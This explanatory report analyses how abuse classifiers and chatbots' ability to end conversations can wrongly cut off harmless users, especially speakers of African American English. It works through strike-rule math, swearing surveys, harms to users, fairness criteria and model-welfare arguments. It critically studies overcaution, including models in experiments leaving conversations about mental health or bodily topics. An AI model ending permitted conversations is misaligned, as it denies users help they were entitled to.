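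Software can run tens of thousands of conversations, but AAE speakers would need to write and check many different scripts, which is slower and more expensive. A smaller study could concentrate on difficult cases, where wrongful endings are probably more common. It could show that a model treats two dialects differently, but researchers would need records of real endings from the companies that run the chatbots to estimate how many ordinary users lose a conversation because of the difference.

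## How small error rates become ended conversations

Conduct classifiers often score one message at a time, but when a chat is wrongly ended, the user loses the whole conversation. Because a chat contains many messages, a classifier that misjudges very few of them can still end a large share of chats.

No company appears to publish the figures needed to calculate how often classifier errors end conversations in a real product, so this example is invented. Two groups of users, A and B, write equally harmless messages. A classifier wrongly flags 1% of group A's messages and 2% of group B's, a smaller gap than many that researchers have measured between dialects. Each user sends 30 messages per chat.

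### One flag or three

Suppose first that a single flag ends the chat. The user keeps it only if the classifier passes all 30 messages. If *p* is the false positive rate and each error is independent of the others, the chance of passing *n* messages in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of losing the chat is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A classifier that is right about 99% of harmless messages from group A and 98% from group B can still end many harmless conversations. If a single flag ends a conversation and errors are independent, the chance that a harmless 30-message conversation is ended is 26% for group A (1 − 0.99^30) and 45% for group B (1 − 0.98^30).

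A strike rule is the obvious way to prevent this. If the system waits for three flags, a harmless chat ends only when the classifier makes three separate mistakes. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* flags in *n* messages, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* messages get the flags:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

In group A, 74.0% of harmless chats get no flags, 22.4% get one and 3.3% get two, leaving 0.33% with three or more. The same calculation gives 2.2% for group B. The table shows how the result changes with the number of flags required.

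| Flags needed to end the chat | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 12% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 2.2% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.022% | 0.29% | 13 |

Waiting for three flags helps both groups greatly. Of 1,000 harmless chats in group B, about 22 end instead of 455. But it helps group A even more, so the ratio between the groups rises from 1.7 to 6.5. A mistake on any one message is twice as likely in group B, so mistakes on three particular messages are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely. The actual ratio is a little lower because the formula also includes the chance that the other messages pass, which is smaller for group B.

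On these assumptions, group B is clearly better off with the strike rule. Reporting only the ratio would make the rule look harmful, but the ratio is still needed alongside the number of wrongful endings because it shows the growing disparity.

### Errors that repeat

The calculation assumes that a flag on one message doesn't make a flag on the next more likely. That would be reasonable if the classifier's mistakes were random. But if it flags a harmless message because of a word or spelling the writer often uses, it will probably flag that person's other messages too.

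The classifier could average 2% for group B by flagging everyone in the group occasionally or by flagging a few people often. In the most concentrated case in the next table, it flags a tenth of group B's speakers 20% of the time and never flags the others, which still averages to 2% (0.1 × 20%).

| Who in group B gets the flags | Their false positive rate | Group B's chats ended by one flag | Group B's chats ended by three flags |
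|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 45% | 2.2% |
| Half the speakers | 4% | 35% | 5.8% |
| A quarter | 8% | 23% | 10.9% |
| A tenth | 20% | 10.0% | 9.6% |

If a tenth of group B's speakers get all of its flags, ending chats after one flag ends almost all of their chats and none of the other speakers' chats. Requiring three flags barely helps them. They average six flags in 30 messages, so about 96% of their chats still end, which is 9.6% of all chats in group B. If group A's errors are random, 0.33% of its chats end, so group B's rate is about 29 times as high.

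A three-strike rule filters out random errors because they rarely happen three times in the same chat. It can't filter out an error caused by how a person writes, because the cause is present in every message. The second and third flags then repeat the first mistake, even though they look like further evidence against the user.

Requiring more flags doesn't solve this. With a five-flag rule, the chance of a wrongful ending in group A is about 1 in 86,000, but the most affected tenth of group B still lose 74% of their chats. A company that tested the rule mainly on people like those in group A would conclude that wrongful endings had almost disappeared.

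When errors repeat for the same speakers, those speakers also lose more chats over time. Suppose everyone in group B has 50 chats under the three-flag rule. If the errors are random, each person loses about one chat on average. If a tenth of the speakers get all the flags, each of them loses about 48 chats and everyone else loses none.

The comparison with group A depends on group A's errors being random. If a twentieth of its speakers also had a false positive rate of 20% and the rest had none, its average would still be 1%, but 4.8% of its chats would end under the three-flag rule. Group B's rate would then be only twice as high. Repeated errors make a strike rule less effective for any group, but they increase the disparity only if one group has more of them.

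Indirect evidence suggests that some detectors make errors of this kind. For example, the classifier trained on Davidson's 2017 data would flag most posts by a person who regularly used the n-word ending in -a with friends. Ghimire's test of toxic-bert is also consistent with concentrated errors, since a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the gap between dialects. But the test counted tweets, and many different people could have written the high-scoring ones. No published study appears to report how often a classifier flags the same harmless user within a chat, so the size of the effect is unknown.

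The topic of a conversation can have the same effect as a person's style. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about coming out may write "gay" in a dozen messages, and a classifier that reacts to the word would make the same mistake each time. These errors usually stop when the topic changes, but errors caused by a user's dialect continue in later chats.

A language model that can leave at any turn also has many chances to misjudge the user. Its errors are unlikely to be independent either, because it rereads most of the same conversation each time. Rereading can help if an earlier message explains a later one, but if the model has misread the user's tone from the start, waiting a few turns may not correct the mistake. An instruction to leave only after several attempts at redirection could then fail in the same way as a strike rule, although nobody has measured whether it does.

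### Why most endings can be wrong

As with single messages, most endings can be wrong even when wrongful endings are rare, because harmless chats far outnumber abusive ones. Suppose that 0.5% of chats in both groups are truly abusive and that the three-flag rule ends 90% of those. If *b* is the share of chats that are abusive, *s* the share of abusive chats that the system ends and *w* the share of acceptable chats that it ends, precision is:

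*b* × *s* ÷ [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *w*]

The table applies this to 100,000 chats from each group.

| Per 100,000 chats | Group A | Group B, random errors | Group B, a tenth of speakers get all the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive chats ended | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Acceptable chats ended | 330 | 2,161 | 9,510 |
| Precision | 58% | 17% | 4.5% |

An ended chat is therefore reasonable, though weak, evidence of abuse in group A. In group B, more than four in five endings are wrong, even if the errors are random. The difference comes entirely from false positives, since abuse is equally common in both groups and the system catches it equally well.

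With random errors, a company would end 2,611 chats in group B and 780 in group A. If it looked only at those counts, it could wrongly conclude that group B was more than three times as abusive. If employees then used the counts to decide whom to watch more closely, they would scrutinize group B more because of the classifier's mistakes.

Overall precision can hide the problem when the affected group is small. If group B makes up 10% of chats and its errors are random, overall precision is 47%, not far below group A's 58%, but group B would account for 42% of all wrongful endings.

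The results also depend heavily on how common abuse is. If 5% of chats were abusive instead of 0.5%, precision would be 93% in group A and 69% in group B. If the share were 0.05%, precision would fall to 12% in group A and 2% in group B. A developer needs a realistic estimate of the abuse rate before judging a classifier, but most of the available figures don't measure that rate.

### How often people swear at chatbots

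In November 2026, news outlets widely reported that a third of American chatbot users swear at or insult their chatbots. The figure comes from the analytics company Searchable. It analyzed 8 million messages sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*. Users had apparently shared the messages voluntarily. Searchable's heads of content and digital PR commented on the results, which suggests that the study was at least partly publicity. Its counts may still be accurate, but people who volunteer their chats may differ from other users.

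Searchable found that users sent chatbots an average of 19.1 swear words or slurs per 10,000 words, or about one in every 520, according to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* At that rate, a chat of 30 messages with 20 words each would contain slightly more than one such word on average. A system that ended a chat over any swear word could therefore end many chats.

The average also hides differences between people. Two thirds of users did not swear at or insult a chatbot all year, so the words probably came mostly from a minority. If a classifier reacted to those words, it would keep flagging the same people, much as in the concentrated version of the example.

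Counting swear words cannot establish how much abuse there is, because people swear for many reasons. A user who types "wtf, that actually worked" is pleased with the chatbot. In Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’*, linguists who studied 1.7 billion words of online text from 20 English-speaking regions write that swearing helps people vent, cope and feel closer to one another. They found 597 forms of swear words, including creative spellings and acronyms such as "wtf".

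Of the messages that Searchable counted as hostile, 52% followed a failure by the chatbot, such as ignoring an instruction, giving a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstanding a request (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*). Most of the users who sent these messages were probably just frustrated, which Anthropic's rule against "sustained and needless" abuse allows. The share of users who break that rule must be far below a third, but the study gives no estimate of it, so the 0.5% in the worked example is an assumption.

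Surveys of rudeness to AI give very different results because they measure different things. In a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, nearly 70% of users admitted swearing at one out of frustration, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. In Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai*, only 7% of 2,000 respondents described themselves as sometimes impolite, meaning they swear or are abrupt with AI. The Tidio result includes people who lost their temper once, whereas Talker Research asked people to choose the description that best fitted their approach. Both figures are shares of people, not the share of conversations that are abusive.

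The data on swearing show differences between groups that a classifier could turn into unequal treatment. NEWStalk 870 reports that men used 33% more derogatory language with chatbots than women did. The linguists found that Americans and Britons swear online more often than Australians. None of the news reports gives results by race or dialect, so the study can't show whether speakers of African American English (AAE) swear at chatbots more or less often than others.

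A strike rule could enlarge even the fairly small difference between men and women. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless messages in proportion to how often each group swears, at 1% for women and 1.33% for men. If the errors are random, the three-flag rule would wrongly end men's 30-message chats 2.2 times as often as women's. This is only an illustration, because a good classifier would not flag harmless swearing at all.

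### What else can multiply errors

Using a classifier built for social media in a chat is another source of error, and the one with the strongest evidence. Hate speech detectors are designed to detect hostility toward people, and Zeng and colleagues found that few of the messages flagged only by OpenAI's moderation system targeted the assistant. If a developer used such flags to end chats over abuse of the chatbot, most of those endings could be wrongful even if the flags were correct under the detector's own policy.

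Tests on social media data can also make a classifier look much more precise than it will be in a chat. Annotators labeled 77% of tweets in the 2017 dataset as offensive. If 77% of chats in the worked example were abusive, precision would be above 99% in both groups, despite group B's random errors. If 0.5% were abusive, the same error rates would give precision of 58% and 17%. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing about the product from the precision measured on the dataset. No one yet knows whether the gap between dialects grows or shrinks when a classifier moves from Twitter to chat.

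A mistaken warning can make an innocent user angry, and the angry reply may then be flagged too. Searchable's study provides some support for this, since 葉 reports that 8% of hostile messages came after the chatbot refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. But the 8% is a share of hostile messages, so researchers would also need to know how many lectures users received to work out how often a lecture provokes hostility. A refusal also differs from a warning about the user's own conduct, which might cause more anger because it accuses the user of something.

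Suppose the system warns a user after the first flag and ends the chat after the third. If one in ten users responds to a mistaken warning with two angry messages, and the classifier flags both, wrongful endings rise from 0.33% to about 2.8% in group A and from 2.2% to about 6.3% in group B. These endings count as wrongful because the angry replies are treated as acceptable frustration. The ratio between the groups' rates falls, but both groups lose more chats. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and no published study appears to measure how people respond to a mistaken warning.

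Anger after a warning also makes the original mistake harder to notice. A reviewer who reads the end of the chat will see an angry user and may decide that the classifier was right. If the company uses ended chats as examples of abuse in training, the classifier could learn from the reaction that its error provoked. This feedback loop is possible, but there is no public evidence that it has happened in a chatbot.

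Searchable's results suggest that users can also stay angry because the chatbot fails to fix the original problem. According to its staff, quoted by 24 Канал, chatbots resolved 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones by the end of the conversation. They left 35% of the complaints with swearing unfixed, compared with 24% of the calm ones. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, apparently by mistake.) A user who swears may therefore be more likely to get the same wrong answer and swear again. The comparison does not show that swearing caused the worse results, because people may swear more when a problem is hard to solve.

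Flags can also add up across chats. If the three-flag limit applies across five chats instead of one chat, the classifier has 150 messages in which to make mistakes. If errors are random, a harmless user has a 19% chance of reaching three flags in group A and a 58% chance in group B. The strike rule was meant to excuse occasional mistakes, but if old flags never expire, almost everyone who uses the product enough will eventually reach the limit.

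This calculation applies only to a product that keeps such a count. Auren took past infractions into account, but its language model made the decision. Anthropic has not said publicly whether ended chats count against an account.

The effect of long agent tasks, in which an AI system works through many steps on its own, is the most uncertain. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. Claude can end conversations in its programming tool as well as in ordinary chats. If a long task includes 100 user messages, the three-flag rule would wrongly end 7.9% of group A's sessions and 32% of group B's, again assuming random errors.

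But a longer task doesn't always mean more messages from the user. Someone may give an agent one instruction and leave it to work for hours, so a conduct classifier has few messages to score. The risk would be higher if the classifier also scored the files the agent reads. A programmer working on a content filter might have a list of slurs in the project, and the classifier could flag the list as abuse each time the agent opened it. There appears to be no published evidence on how often either happens.

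## Who bears the cost of a wrongful ending

The harm from a wrongful ending depends on what the user loses along with the conversation. If the user can open a new chat at once, the ending may cause only a minute's annoyance. If the chatbot is the only way to reach a bank, or the user is asking for help in a crisis, it can do serious harm. Most evidence on how people experience such losses comes from social media, voice assistants and companion chatbots, so applying it to wrongful endings is an inference.

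### What the user loses

A user whose chat is wrongly ended always loses the current thread. If a student has spent two hours planning an essay with a chatbot and the chat closes, the student may still be able to read it, but a new chat starts without that context. Ensign and colleagues list the interruption of long or especially valuable conversations among the risks of letting models leave. Claude's design reduces this loss by letting the user edit an earlier message and continue from there. The loss would be greater in a product that deleted closed chats. Starting again also takes more effort for people who type slowly because of a disability or who write in a second language.

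An unfinished task can leave the user worse off than before. An AI agent rebooking a trip might cancel the old flight and end the session before buying the new ticket. A coding agent could leave a program half changed. The developer can limit the damage by saving the agent's progress and having the agent finish or undo its current step before it ends the session.

A user whose account is suspended loses much more than one whose conversation is ended, including their other conversations, stored files and the rest of a paid subscription. A refund would cover the fee but not the lost work. The loss is smaller if the suspension is short or the user can still download their data.

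Some companies may offer a service only through an AI agent. A customer who disputes a bank charge can't go to a competitor, because only the bank that made the charge can correct it. If the agent transfers the call to an employee, the customer loses little. But if every new call reaches the same agent, the customer will probably speak the same way and be cut off again. The harm is greater if the customer faces a deadline, such as the last day to cancel a contract.

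The loss may be greatest for someone in distress. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk, but this protects only people whose risk the model detects. A person in crisis may swear or write in capital letters without mentioning self-harm, and so appear abusive. In experiments by Ensign and colleagues, users' mental health concerns could lead a model to leave the conversation. The small Qwen model's stated reason was the difficulty of such an emotional topic. A closing message with a crisis line's number would help. Opening a new chat might not help much, because the person would have to tell their story again.

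Ending a conversation can hurt people even when it wastes none of their time. Models chose to leave conversations about subjects that might seem gross, and Ensign and colleagues warn that this could make people ashamed of normal bodily functions.

### Removals on social media

Social media companies have removed posts and accounts for many years, so researchers can study who loses them. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed 909 users about whether a site had removed their posts or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

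| Group | Had a post removed | Had an account removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white users | 16% |
| White | No significant difference from Black users | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

The differences held up when the researchers accounted for age, income, education and other characteristics. But the groups had lost different kinds of posts. In a closer analysis of 207 people's answers, 14 of the 66 transgender participants said a site had removed a post as adult content although it followed the rules. Eleven of the 100 Black participants described losing posts about racism or racial justice. Among 70 conservatives, only one described a removal of that kind, but 14 described losing posts that contained clear misinformation. Two groups can therefore have similar removal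 rates even if one loses far more acceptable posts. Likewise, a count of ended conversations by group can't show how many were ended wrongfully.

Haimson and colleagues relied on people's own reports and could not check what the sites had removed. Participants attributed about 23% of the removals to other users acting as moderators. The link to abuse detectors is weak, because only 11 of the 207 people described removals over swearing, and three over a slur for their own group. The survey is good evidence that marginalized users report more removals, but it doesn't show that misread dialect or reclaimed slurs caused the removals.

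People who lose posts or accounts can also lose income and support. Haimson and colleagues cite research on sex workers, for whom frequent removals can cause heavy losses, and on transgender people who depend on online communities. Mayworm and colleagues regard unequal treatment as a harm in itself, because it repeats inequities that marginalized people experience elsewhere. That harm could also arise when a chatbot wrongly ends a conversation, even if the user can start a new one in seconds. The practical losses differ more, because someone whose post is removed loses an audience, while a private chat usually has no audience and its user loses help.

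### Changing how one speaks or writes

People who expect a system to misjudge them may change their language to avoid it. The clearest evidence comes from voice assistants, which make more mistakes with African American English. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African Americans keep a video diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke so the technology would understand them, and 20 said having to do this bothered them. The researchers recruited only people who already blamed errors on their way of speaking, so the share of all African American users who change their speech is probably lower.

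Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, studied 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. In Atlanta, 58% said they changed how they spoke when speech technology failed. A Gulf Coast participant described using a "white voice" with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Some participants blamed themselves for the failures even though they knew the developers had not designed the technology for people like them. One said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

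Half of the participants chose "stop using technology" as one of their responses to failure. Liang and Wassink interpret this as giving up voice technology completely. But all the participants said they used it regularly, so many of them may have meant that they stopped only for the time being. The study also had no comparison group of standard English speakers, who sometimes have to repeat themselves too.

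In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users of AI writing tools also described extra work, feelings of inadequacy and a loss of control over their own language when the software kept correcting them. *My LLM might Mimic AAE -- But When Should it?* (2025) argues that the need to switch out of African American English extends to chatbots. Chance and colleagues report that people on social media replace letters with asterisks or use coded words to get past filters.

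Abusive users can adapt too, which Ensign and colleagues list among the risks of an exit option. But an abuser only has to disguise the abuse to avoid detection, while a wrongly flagged person has to give up an ordinary way of speaking. That person may also get worse help. For example, someone who avoids the word "gay" when asking a chatbot about sexual health will probably ask less clearly.

The evidence on disability and second languages also mostly concerns speech. *Voice-Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* reviews the use of voice assistants by people with Parkinson's disease and other conditions that affect speech. It notes that a second-language accent may increase errors, and that the technology gives little feedback about why recognition failed. It also advises speech therapists to check whether the technology causes undue frustration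 or psychological harm. In writing, a short, blunt request from someone still learning English could seem rude, and a person with poor eyesight might type in capital letters, which led some models to leave conversations in experiments by Ensign and colleagues. These risks are plausible, but the studies do not measure them.

### Being left by a machine

Experiments on exclusion suggest that people can mind being ignored by a computer. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes a study by Zadro and colleagues in which participants played catch with two other figures on a screen. Those who rarely received the ball felt angrier and had a lower sense of belonging, self-esteem and control than the others. This happened even when they knew that a computer controlled the other figures and that every throw was scripted.

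Other results point to a milder effect. In *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014), a virtual bartender gave some participants less attention than others. The neglected participants noticed, but participants overall reported more positive than negative changes in their feelings and found the bartender friendly. These results cover all participants, so they could hide some hurt among the neglected ones. According to the title of a study cited in *Beyond Attention* (2025), exclusion by robot coworkers "hurts less". None of these experiments involved a machine accusing someone of abuse, which might hurt more because it judges the person's behavior.

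People can react strongly when they lose a companion chatbot. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analyzed posts in five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, 10% discussed the disruption or end of such a relationship, for example because a company had changed the model or the user had deleted the app. Grief was most intense among users who saw the companion as very humanlike. Users who had chosen the ending showed a greater sense of closure. Users who thought they could reverse a change often got stuck trying to fix it, and the same could happen to someone who doesn't know why a chat ended.

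Safety measures can cause this distress too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors necessary, but they report that several users described it as "absolute hell". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in about a fifth of posts about Character.AI. One user described intense grief over losing access to a chatbot they had used to cope with loneliness. People are more likely to post when they are upset, so neither study shows how common such grief is. Losing a companion is very different from losing one thread with a general assistant. The results suggest that a wrongful ending would hurt most in companion products, especially if it blocked the user from returning.

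How the system ends the conversation may also matter. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion*, a theoretical paper about relationships between people, predicts that open rejection hurts less than silence. If that holds for chatbots, a clear closing message would be kinder than a chat that stops responding. But a message that wrongly accuses the user of abuse could make the hurt worse.

### Protecting other people

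A developer who avoids every wrongful ending will probably let more abuse through. On social media, that abuse reaches other readers as well as its targets, who often belong to the groups that detectors wrongly flag. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice* (2025), which deals with abuse of Black women, cites a call for organizations to penalize people who commit racist abuse and support those who experience it. The DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) counts both wrongful removals and failures to remove abuse as unequal treatment. Some people also use moderation to defend themselves. One person interviewed by Chance and colleagues described local networks that report abusive accounts together so that platforms will act.

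A higher threshold for removing posts on a social media site could spare some Black users from wrongful removals while exposing others to more racist abuse. This tradeoff is weaker in a private chat, because usually nobody else reads the messages. If a user asks a chatbot to write a racist message about a neighbor, the chatbot can withhold the text by refusing. Ending the chat as well adds little protection for the neighbor if the user can open another one. Suspending the account adds more, although the user may turn to another product.

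Employees have a stronger claim to protection. Some companies have a chatbot handle customers first and pass difficult ones to staff, and employees may also have to read conversations that a classifier has flagged. Ending an abusive chat could spare them some insults. Group chats are another exception, since the other members can read what the abusive user writes.

### The model's possible interests

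Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly to protect the model in case it has interests. Ensign and colleagues point out that without an exit, a model could receive intense verbal abuse, say it wants to leave and still have to reply. They see the option to leave as extending the norm of voluntary consent to AI systems, though they are unsure whether consent makes sense for a language model.

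They also acknowledge that if models turn out to have no interests, the engineering effort and the disruption to users will have been for nothing. The option could also affect conversations the model doesn't end. Telling the model it can leave might lead it to expect a distressing exchange and trust the user less, which would make the chatbot worse for people who have done nothing wrong.

The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue in *Claude's Right to Die?* that the conversation-ending tool may harm what Anthropic wants to protect. "Claude" can mean the trained model, which handles many conversations at once, or an *instance*, which begins when a user opens a conversation. They think that if either has interests, it is the instance. Instances don't share what they learn in their conversations, can compete with each other, and can behave very differently when users give them different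 instructions. Each instance therefore seems to have its own beliefs and desires.

The next step relies on the psychological continuity theory of personal identity, which holds that a person continues to exist as long as their beliefs, desires and other mental states form a sufficiently continuous stream. An instance in a new chat does not remember the previous chat, so Goldstein and Lederman conclude that it is a different individual, and that an instance that permanently ends its conversation ends its own life. They think it is morally wrong for Anthropic to present this choice as a harmless exit. They compare it to selling people a gadget that gets them out of awkward social situations without telling them it will also kill them.

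After Claude ends a conversation, the user can continue from an earlier message. Goldstein and Lederman argue that this doesn't save the instance, since few people would count being returned to their 2015 selves as survival. They accept that if the conversation later resumes, the pause is more like dreamless sleep than death.

Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they recognize. If ending a conversation kills an instance, a user also kills one by abandoning a chat for good. They answer in part that the total welfare of all instances may matter more than the survival of each one, so a new chat could make up for the old one. But that answer also weakens their objection to Claude's tool, because a user whose chat Claude ends can start another. A short existence might also be better than a longer one full of abuse, and their point about informed consent doesn't settle whether it is.

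When asked for its opinion, an instance of Claude first called the tool a reasonable safeguard. It became unsure after being asked whether ending a chat was more like a change of activity or more like suicide. This change is weak evidence about its interests, because the question introduced the comparison.

Wrongful endings are harder to justify as protection for the model, even if one rejects the comparison with death. If the user was not abusive, the model had no abuse to escape, so it gains little or nothing to offset the user's loss. If Goldstein and Lederman are right, the model loses too. A model might still have an interest in leaving an unpleasant conversation in which the user broke no rule, but a rule against cruelty doesn't cover that case.

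### What the developer sees

The developer decides how easily a conversation ends, but users bear most of the cost of a wrongful ending. This can lead a developer to choose a stricter system than it would if it paid the full cost. The classifier in the earlier example scores 10,000 messages, 200 of them abusive. We now assume that every flag ends a chat, and we use invented dollar figures. Missing an abusive message costs the developer $1. A wrongful ending costs the user $1, but the developer notices only 10 cents of that in lost business.

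| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages missed | 40 | 100 |
| Chats wrongly ended | 196 | 49 |
| Cost the developer sees | $59.60 | $104.90 |
| Cost including the user's full loss | $236 | $149 |

The developer would choose the lower threshold, although the higher one is better overall. It would choose the higher one only if it counted each wrongful ending as costing more than about 41 cents.

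Companies are more likely to hear about abuse they miss than about users they wrongly turn away. An insulted employee can complain to a manager, but a user who loses a chat may just leave. Liang and Wassink cite research on people who felt that voice assistants took too much effort and raised too many concerns, about 76% of whom would never use one again. A wrongful ending also looks the same as a correct one in the company's records unless someone reviews the conversation.

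Users who stop writing in AAE to avoid flags hide the problem further, because the classifier then makes fewer visible mistakes and the company may conclude that it has improved. Outsiders have even less information than the company. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022) points out that the process behind removals and suspensions is largely invisible, which makes it difficult to assess for bias. Users also may not realize that others have the same trouble. One of Liang and Wassink's participants in Tucson wondered, "why am I the only one struggling with this".

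Developers have some reason to avoid wrongful endings, because unhappy customers can cancel their subscriptions and complain in public. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports that social media users who believed a site was secretly hiding their posts viewed the platform negatively. But the financial pressure is small if the affected group is small. If a group makes up 5% of paying customers and a tenth of them leave, the company loses only 0.5% of its paying customers.

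A developer that wants to find these errors may get help from the people the errors affect. Three quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to provide voice samples to improve the technology. But if the developer doesn't pay them, people already harmed by its errors will also be working to fix them.

### Whether rarity makes the problem minor

If Claude rarely ends conversations, as Anthropic expects, wrongful endings must be rare too. Most will also do the user little harm, so their rarity is a good reason to think that the total harm from this design is small.

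The argument is weaker for other products, where repeated flags may concentrate the endings on a few people. A tiny error rate can also affect many people. If a service handles 100 million chats a day and wrongly ends one in 100,000, that is 1,000 wrongful endings a day.

A few severe cases can also outweigh many mild ones. Suppose that 990 of those 1,000 users lose one minute each, while the other ten each lose an account that takes 20 hours to rebuild. The first group loses 16.5 hours in total and the second loses 200, so 1% of the endings cause 92% of the lost time.

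Anthropic reversed 42,000 account bans in the first half of 2026. These were less than 0.4% of the bans it issued, but each had left someone without an account for a time. It is unknown how many involved misjudged conduct.

Anthropic describes the situations in which Claude should end a conversation as extreme edge cases, but considers them important enough to justify giving it that ability. If rare abuse of a model that may or may not have interests deserves attention, so do rare wrongful endings that harm people.

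## Thresholds, calibration and retraining as remedies

A developer whose detector wrongly flags one group more often than another can move the threshold, adjust the scores or retrain the detector. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on social media posts and news comments. Whether a remedy works depends partly on which definition of fairness the developer chooses, because a classifier can meet one definition without meeting another.

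### Three aims that conflict

A company that wants to treat two groups of users equally could aim for equal false positive rates, so that people who have done nothing wrong run the same risk of being flagged in both groups. It could instead aim for equal *detection rates*, meaning that the classifier flags the same share of each group's abusive messages, or for *calibration* within each group. A calibrated score matches the real frequency, so about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 break the rule. If the classifier outputs only a flag or no flag, calibration within groups requires equal precision, so that a flag is equally strong evidence against a user from either group.

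Equal detection rates, equal precision and equal false positive rates conflict when abuse is more common in one group. Suppose 1% of one group's messages are abusive and 2% of another's, and in both groups the classifier catches 80% of abusive messages and 80% of its flags are correct (its precision). In 100,000 messages from the first group, it catches 800 of the 1,000 abusive ones and wrongly flags 200 of the 99,000 acceptable ones, a false positive rate of 0.20%. In 100,000 messages from the second group, it catches 1,600 of the 2,000 abusive ones and wrongly flags 400 of the 98,000 acceptable ones, a false positive rate of 0.41%.

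Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If *b* is the base rate (the share of messages that are abusive), *PPV* the precision, *TPR* the detection rate and *FPR* the false positive rate, then:

*FPR* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*] × *TPR*

The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for every classifier. For a given base rate, the company can choose two of the other three quantities, which determine the third. The table shows the company's options for the group with more abuse.

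| | Detection rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 1% abuse | 80% | 80% | 0.20% |
| Group with 2% abuse, equal detection and precision | 80% | 80% | 0.41% |
| Group with 2% abuse, equal precision and false positives | 40% | 80% | 0.20% |
| Group with 2% abuse, equal detection and false positives | 80% | 89% | 0.20% |

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The program's developer answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so high-risk ratings could not be equally accurate for both groups without unequal error rates.

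In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. Applied to abuse detection, their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' abusive messages, and equal average scores for their acceptable messages. A classifier can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof also applies to human judges.

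This conflict does not fully explain the dialect gap. Kim and colleagues tested an image filter on prompts in African American English (AAE) and standard English, and made harmful prompts equally common in both. The filter still flagged harmless AAE prompts about twice as often. Base rates would also have to differ greatly to explain a large gap. If one group's false positive rate is four times another's, and precision and detection rates are equal, abuse must be about four times as common in the first group.

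No published study appears to show whether any group of users abuses chatbots more than another, and training labels can't settle the question. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, by Matan Halevy and colleagues, reports that annotators labeled 98% of the likely African American English (AAE) tweets in the 2017 Twitter dataset toxic, compared with 80% of those in standard English. A developer who took those labels as true base rates would accept extra wrong flags for AAE speakers as mathematically unavoidable, even though the annotators may have misread the dialect.

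### Which aim fits a wrongful ending

The best fairness criterion depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. Ending a chat is far milder than detention, but it can also penalize someone who did nothing wrong, so equal false positive rates, counted over whole conversations, fit it best. If a flag only sends the conversation to an employee, equal rates of missed cases or calibration may matter more.

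People who care about different harms will disagree. An employee who takes over abusive chats has reason to care about detection. Someone worried about the model's possible interests may care how much abuse the system stops in total, not which group sent it. There is also a principled case for calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. But a harmless user from a group with more abuse has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of being flagged.

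The last row of the table looks like the best compromise for ending chats. Innocent users are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups, and the classifier catches the same share of abuse in each, but a flag is stronger evidence of abuse in one group than in the other. Chouldechova also thinks it may be preferable, at least in some cases, to let precision differ.

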